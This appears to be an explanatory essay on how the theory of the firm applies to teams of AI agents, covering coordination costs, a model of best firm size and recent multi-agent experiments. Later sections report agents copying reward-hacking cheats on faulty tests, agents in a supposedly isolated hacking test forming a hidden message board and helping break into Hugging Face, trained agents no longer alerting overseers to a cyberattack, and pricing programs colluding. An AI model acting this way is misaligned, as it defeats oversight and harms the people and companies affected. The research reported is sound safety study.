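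Coase's reasoning doesn't depend on the workers being human. It implies that if AI agents can coordinate more cheaply than people, firms made of them will be larger than firms made of people.

### How AI workers might differ from employees

Imas and colleagues argue that human firms become less efficient as they grow because people have limited attention and memory, know a lot that they cannot put into words, and have their own careers to think about. Copies of one AI model might avoid these problems because they start with the same knowledge, can pass on all their working notes, and have no reason to seek a promotion at a colleague's expense.

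Genewein and colleagues list further advantages of digital minds. A company can copy an AI system's memories as well as its code. If the copies are similar enough, they can also directly share what they learn, by averaging the changes each one's experience would make to the network. A company could train one specialist, run thousands of copies while there was work for them, and then pause them without losing anything.

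The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar case in a 2025 essay on fully automated firms. He thought people paid too much attention to how clever a single AI might be and too little to what many copies could do together. For example, a company could put copies of its best manager in charge of every team. It could also copy a whole successful team, whereas today's firms struggle to reproduce their culture in a new office.

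These advantages may have drawbacks. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Neil Lawrence that slow communication has been useful to people. Because people can say little in the time they have, they must form simple, general ideas of the world and of one another. Minds that can exchange everything may never need to form such ideas. Copies also share one another's weaknesses, so a hundred of them may all miss the same mistake.

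Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, question whether AI workers will lack aims of their own. An employment contract cannot cover every situation, and neither can the rewards developers use to train an AI system. The trained system may be very good at pursuing a goal that nobody can identify with certainty. An AI agent has no career to protect, but its employer may know less about its goals than about a human employee's.

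### A model of the best size

Imas and colleagues turned Coase's question into a formula. Suppose a firm has *m* workers with average skill *s* and average coordination ability *c*. In the example they use to introduce their model, each worker produces

*s* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

The middle term, the gain from dividing the work, rises quickly while the firm is small and then levels off at about 5.75. The last term is the effect of coordination. If *c* is below 1, this term shrinks as the firm grows, because each worker loses more from divided attention than they gain from building on colleagues' work.

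Output per worker is highest when the gain from dividing the work a little further exactly equals the extra coordination loss. In proportional terms, adding a worker brings a gain of 1.75/(1 + *m*)² and a loss of (1 − *c*)/(1 + *m*). These are equal when

*m* = 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1

The best size is six workers if *c* is 0.75, about 57 if it is 0.97, and 174 if it is 0.99. Once *c* passes 1, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker.

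Skill does not appear in the formula for the best size. The table gives output per worker for firms of different sizes.

| Workers | Skill 5, *c* = 0.75 | Skill 10, *c* = 0.75 | Skill 5, *c* = 0.97 | Skill 5, *c* = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 20.2 | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| 6 | 13.8 | 27.6 | 21.1 | 23.3 |
| 57 | 10.1 | 20.2 | 24.7 | 30.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 10.2 | 23.3 | 33.0 |

Doubling everyone's skill doubles output at every size, so six workers is still best. Better coordination moves the best size upwards.

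In the researchers' imaginary economy, coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, while writers score 1 for coding and 9 for writing. A firm needs both, so its skill is the harmonic mean of its average coding score and its average writing score, which stays low if either is low. A coder or writer alone has a skill of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of each has a skill of 5. An AI that scored 3 on both tasks would have a skill of 3, which is higher than any one person's but lower than the team's.

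The economy also has coordinators, who score only 1 on both tasks but have a *c* of 0.97. A coordinator would rank last on a test of individual ability, yet adding one to a team of three coders and three writers raises the firm's output from about 83 to 91.

Imas and colleagues then add AI workers, which a firm can copy for a fixed price. If the AI becomes better than any human at both tasks but coordinates only as well as the average person, the best all-AI firm still has about seven copies. If its coordination ability passes 1, a single giant firm takes over any market large enough to buy what it makes. In a small market, limited demand keeps firms small. Firms may shrink again as AI coordination keeps improving, because fewer agents can meet demand.

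The change could be abrupt. Raising *c* from 0.97 to 0.99 triples the best size, and Imas and colleagues warn that an improvement too small to show up on any benchmark could reorganise an economy that was close to the threshold. This takeoff would differ from one in which a single system redesigns itself, because the organisations that agents formed might become far more powerful while the agents themselves hardly improved.

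The researchers stress that these scenarios follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts. They also call the formula in their example somewhat ad hoc. The result about skill follows directly from their assumption that skill multiplies output equally at every size. In practice, a cleverer agent might also write clearer messages and notice sooner that a colleague had misunderstood, so skill and coordination could improve together. The model is mainly useful for showing that researchers should measure whether output rises faster or more slowly than the number of agents.

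### What more agents add

Whether teamwork helps AI agents depends first on the task. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) of Google Research report tests of 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Working in teams greatly improved results on tasks that agents could split and do in parallel, but worsened them on tasks where each step depended on the last, a weakness that human firms share. According to Imas and colleagues, adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39% to 70%.

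The largest controlled experiment, reported in *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), used up to 1,024 agents. The agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and had six hours to recreate a complex program without seeing its code or using the internet. They had no manager. Each agent read what the others were doing, announced a piece of work it would take on, tested the result and merged it into the shared program. Zhan and colleagues measured how many of a set of tests the new program passed.

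On the five hardest programs in the benchmark, the average score rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128. On one of them, the document converter pandoc, one agent scored 33.9%, 128 agents scored 50.9% and 1,024 agents scored 55.1%. Doubling the number of agents therefore raised the pandoc score by an average of about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents, and about 1.4 points after that.

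Larger groups also worked faster, but they used more computing to reach the same point. On pandoc, eight agents had passed the 30% mark by the 90-minute check, 32 agents by the one-hour check and 128 agents by the half-hour check, which is about 12, 32 and 64 hours of agent time. The largest group had 16 times as many agents as the smallest, reached the mark roughly three times as fast and used about five times as much computing. These figures are approximate because the researchers checked only every half hour.

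Zhan and colleagues also found that the agents organised themselves in new ways as their numbers grew, although all of them had received the same instructions. Groups of eight agreed on how their parts of the work would fit together. In groups of 128, agents began to choose reviewers by experience and to reuse procedures others had worked out. With 1,024 agents, several specialised in merging other agents' work, and an agent with finished code would contact a few of them and use the first to reply.

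### One large team or many small ones

Adding agents to a team can also make it perform worse. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of using 100 copies of a small AI model for 12 hours: working alone, in ten teams of ten, or in one team of 100. Team members shared a forum but had no manager or fixed roles. In every case an automatic scorer picked the best solution. The tasks included speeding up code for AI chips and writing proofs that a computer could check.

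Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks. The researchers also built a single team of 100 for four of the tasks, and the ten smaller teams beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%. A single team's score fell on all four when it grew from 64 to 100 members. On two of the tasks, 100 agents working together did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone.

Wang and colleagues explain this with the same formula that Robert Miles used for the best idea from a human team. On a task about classifying data, single agents scored 52.1 on average with a spread of 11.8, and teams of ten scored 79.0 with a spread of 8.5. The formula gives

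- best of 100 agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 ≈ 82
- best of ten teams: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 ≈ 92

Collaboration raised the average by far more than the project lost by making fewer attempts. One team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it has no other result to use if it settles on a poor idea.

Ten teams working separately on the same problem resemble ten small firms competing for a contract. In Coase's terms, competition outperformed the giant firm in this experiment, even though every worker was a copy of the same model. But the customer could judge every product instantly and at almost no cost, and nobody used the work of nine of the ten teams. Competition would be less attractive for a task such as running a hospital, where it may take years to find out which plan was best.

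### Which jobs are worth sharing

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) studied a more conventional arrangement, in which a lead agent hands out work and combines the results. They tested it on all 200 programs in the benchmark; Zhan and colleagues had used only the hardest five. Teams did better than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much.

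The benefit of extra workers depended on their job. When they only explored how the original program behaved and helped plan the new one, the score kept rising up to 16 workers, the largest number tested. When they wrote or checked the code, the score stopped rising after four workers. Extra programmers split the code into more files, which the lead then had to fit together, and extra checkers found little new.

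Planning was so valuable partly because the agents had to discover what the program did. On a smaller set of tasks where they already had the program's layout, dividing up the programming helped more. A manager of human programmers would probably expect both results.

Samway and colleagues also let agents send messages to each other while they worked. This did not improve the scores, and it lowered them for teams made of the weakest model. In one set of teams, agents sent 84% of their messages to the lead, mostly about things the lead would have learned anyway when the work was finished. Workers wrote to one another less than once per task.

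So AI agents have hardly used the fast, complete communication that they could have in theory. In all of these experiments, they communicated much as office workers do, through written messages and shared files. None of the teams merged their members' memories or averaged what they had learned.

### The time that coordination takes

Zarov and colleagues also measured the share of working time that agents in their small firms spent dealing with each other. It rose from 12% for a chief executive with one specialist to 30% for a chief executive with eight. If every agent had talked to every other, it would have risen to 96%. If messages had passed only between managers and the agents under them, it would have risen to about 21%. The measured 30% is much closer to the second pattern.

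They had partly learned this. Zarov and colleagues rewarded the whole group for its results and never told it how to organise itself. During training, agents with the role of lead rose from about 1% to 11% of those hired for software projects. Plans increasingly had one agent write most of the code while others tested and reviewed it, instead of giving each agent a separate part of the program. The software engineer Fred Brooks recommended a similar arrangement for human programmers in 1975 and compared it to a surgeon with assistants.

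Groups that hardly coordinated and groups that coordinated a great deal both scored below average. Small groups did best when they spent 5% to 15% of their working time on coordination, and large groups when they spent 15% to 20%.

The main benefit of using a firm instead of a single agent was speed. When Zarov and colleagues gave a single agent as much thinking time as the whole group combined, it recovered about four fifths of the group's advantage, but the group finished in about a third of the time.

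### Whether coordination ability is below 1

The most direct estimate comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who analysed how the output of groups of agents grows with their number. Imas and colleagues report that Ord's figures imply an exponent between 0.48 and 0.68, which they treat as an estimate of *c*. Doubling the number of agents would then raise total output by about 40% to 60%, so output per agent would fall by 20% to 30%. Zarov and colleagues found a slightly lower exponent, 0.41, for lines of code.

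Putting Ord's range into the formula for the best size gives only two to four agents. That number should not be taken literally, because the 1.75 in the formula is an invented figure. But all the evidence suggests that *c* is well below 1 for the AI systems tested so far. The score on pandoc rose more slowly after 128 agents, adding programmers beyond four stopped helping, and teams of 100 did worse than teams of 64.

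Large groups can still be useful, because the estimate ignores the value of finishing early. If *c* is 0.5, 10,000 agents together do 100 times as much as one. They could finish in a day what would take one agent 100 days, but they would use 100 times as much computing. Someone with an important enough problem might gladly accept that.

Zarov and colleagues report that OpenAI had about 10,000 agents running at once in the group that produced its final proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. But many agents can run at once without cooperating closely. According to Imas and colleagues, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in September 2026 that less than 10% of recent breakthroughs were due to agents coordinating, and gave most of the credit to single agents' ability to work on a problem for a long time. He also said that when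 OpenAI trains agents together, they easily fall into working separately instead of dividing the task.

Models may quickly get better at coordinating, since developers have only recently begun to train them for it. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models without this training into the same kind of firm, both did worse than they had alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. The model trained to work in a firm did better than it had alone on 12 of the 16. A human firm can also train its staff to work together, but it has to repeat the training for every new employee.

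### Whether copies share goals

The hope that AI firms will avoid the coordination costs of human firms rests partly on the idea that copies of an AI share the same goals. Yudkowsky listed perfect cooperation between copies among the ways an AI could differ from a corporation, and Imas and colleagues suggest that copies can pursue a common objective.

Identical programs could cooperate even if each pursued only its own interests. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players would both gain from cooperating, but each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2004 result by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz about players that can read each other's code. Two copies of a program with the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to me, and otherwise betray it" will cooperate, and neither could gain by switching to a different program.

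Copies of a language model are no longer identical in this sense once they receive different instructions and read different messages. Zarov and colleagues tested their model in a game called the stag hunt. Eight agents each chose between a small guaranteed reward and a larger one that they would get only if at least six of them chose it. Early in training, 98% chose the larger reward. By the end only 56% did, and groups often failed to reach six. The agents had become more worried that the others would not take the risk, but they did not talk more about their own interests.

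Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents' behaviour can depend heavily on what their colleagues have done. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which had to solve programming problems that came with a faulty test. Correct code would always fail this test. An agent could pass only by writing code tailored to the test, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

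In most of the experiments, the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see a record of their teammates' work that included a cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4% did. The network and the rule against cheating were the same in all three conditions.

Rejecting cheats did not stop agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a rejected or accepted cheat in the record went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may look like permission, which would explain why the word "accepted" made such a difference. Vaid also suggests that any cheat shows other agents a method that works, which would explain why many agents copied rejected cheats.

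Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not always last.

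Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially early on. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a single cheater. That number fell to 12 with one warning and 2 with two warnings. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

The experiments are limited to programming with a faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

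That difference between models would matter a great deal in a firm made of copies, because a company that runs 1,000 copies of one model has in effect hired the same worker 1,000 times. If that worker refuses, the firm may be more honest than any human firm, but if it gives in, few may be left to object.

Agents can also develop a common purpose that nobody gave them. Imas and colleagues describe a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents were being tested on their hacking skills, supposedly in isolation. The agents found a storage area they could all reach and turned it into a message board. Across 70,000 messages, they came to share false beliefs about how the test would be graded, and 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Poor coordination on assigned work evidently did not prevent a large group from coordinating on something else.

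### Whether organisation theory still applies

Parts of the theory of firms will be less useful if the workers are copies of the same AI. Penrose's limit on growth would hardly apply, because a copy needs no training. An AI agent also has no obvious reason to want a luxurious office at the shareholders' expense, as Jensen and Meckling's manager did. Much of what economists know about pay and promotion may not apply either.

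Other parts seem to apply better than expected. AI agents lose time to coordination, benefit from some hierarchy and copy their colleagues' cheating when it goes unpunished. Vaid predicted that cheating would spread, based on research showing that people break rules more readily when they see others do so. Hadfield and Koh's comparison between rewards and contracts suggests that it will also remain difficult to get an agent to do what its employer meant, though the agent's motives may be less familiar.

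Training that makes agents better colleagues may also create problems familiar to managers of people. As the agents in Zarov and colleagues' study learned to work as a firm, they offered each other help more often. But in a test where other agents urged them to join a cyberattack, the share of groups in which any member alerted the people in charge fell from 77% to zero, though no agent joined the attack. Reports also became rare in a second test, about taking control from a human committee. In a third, about an unsafe product, they fell but later largely recovered. Reporting may have fallen because the training rewarded results but never rewarded telling outsiders about a problem.

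It is less clear whether Coase's line between the firm and the market will survive. Genewein and colleagues imagine two societies of advanced AI. In one, enormous numbers of similar agents share everything they learn and cooperate closely, like a single firm. In the other, many kinds of specialists compete and trade. Coase's reasoning favours something like the society of specialists if *c* stays below 1, and the firm-like society, at least in large markets, if *c* passes 1.

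The boundary between firms may also become less clear, because AI agents that belong to different firms can act together without any agreement. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence of the same effect among German petrol stations after they began using such software in 2017. Separate companies could then behave in some respects like one large firm, which would make competition a less reliable restraint on them.

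AI agents also allow tests of organisation theory that were never possible with people, such as running a company twice with the same staff and changing one rule the second time. Vaid did nearly this by showing identical agents the same cheat with a different label. Findings about today's agents may not hold for people, or even for next year's models, but researchers can cheaply repeat the experiments on each new model.

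Most tests of AI still examine one agent at a time. Imas and colleagues recommend also measuring how output changes as copies are added with the same amount of computing for each, which would show whether *c* was approaching 1. Vaid recommends that safety tests let agents see one another's graded work, since a model that almost never cheats alone may cheat nearly every time in a group.
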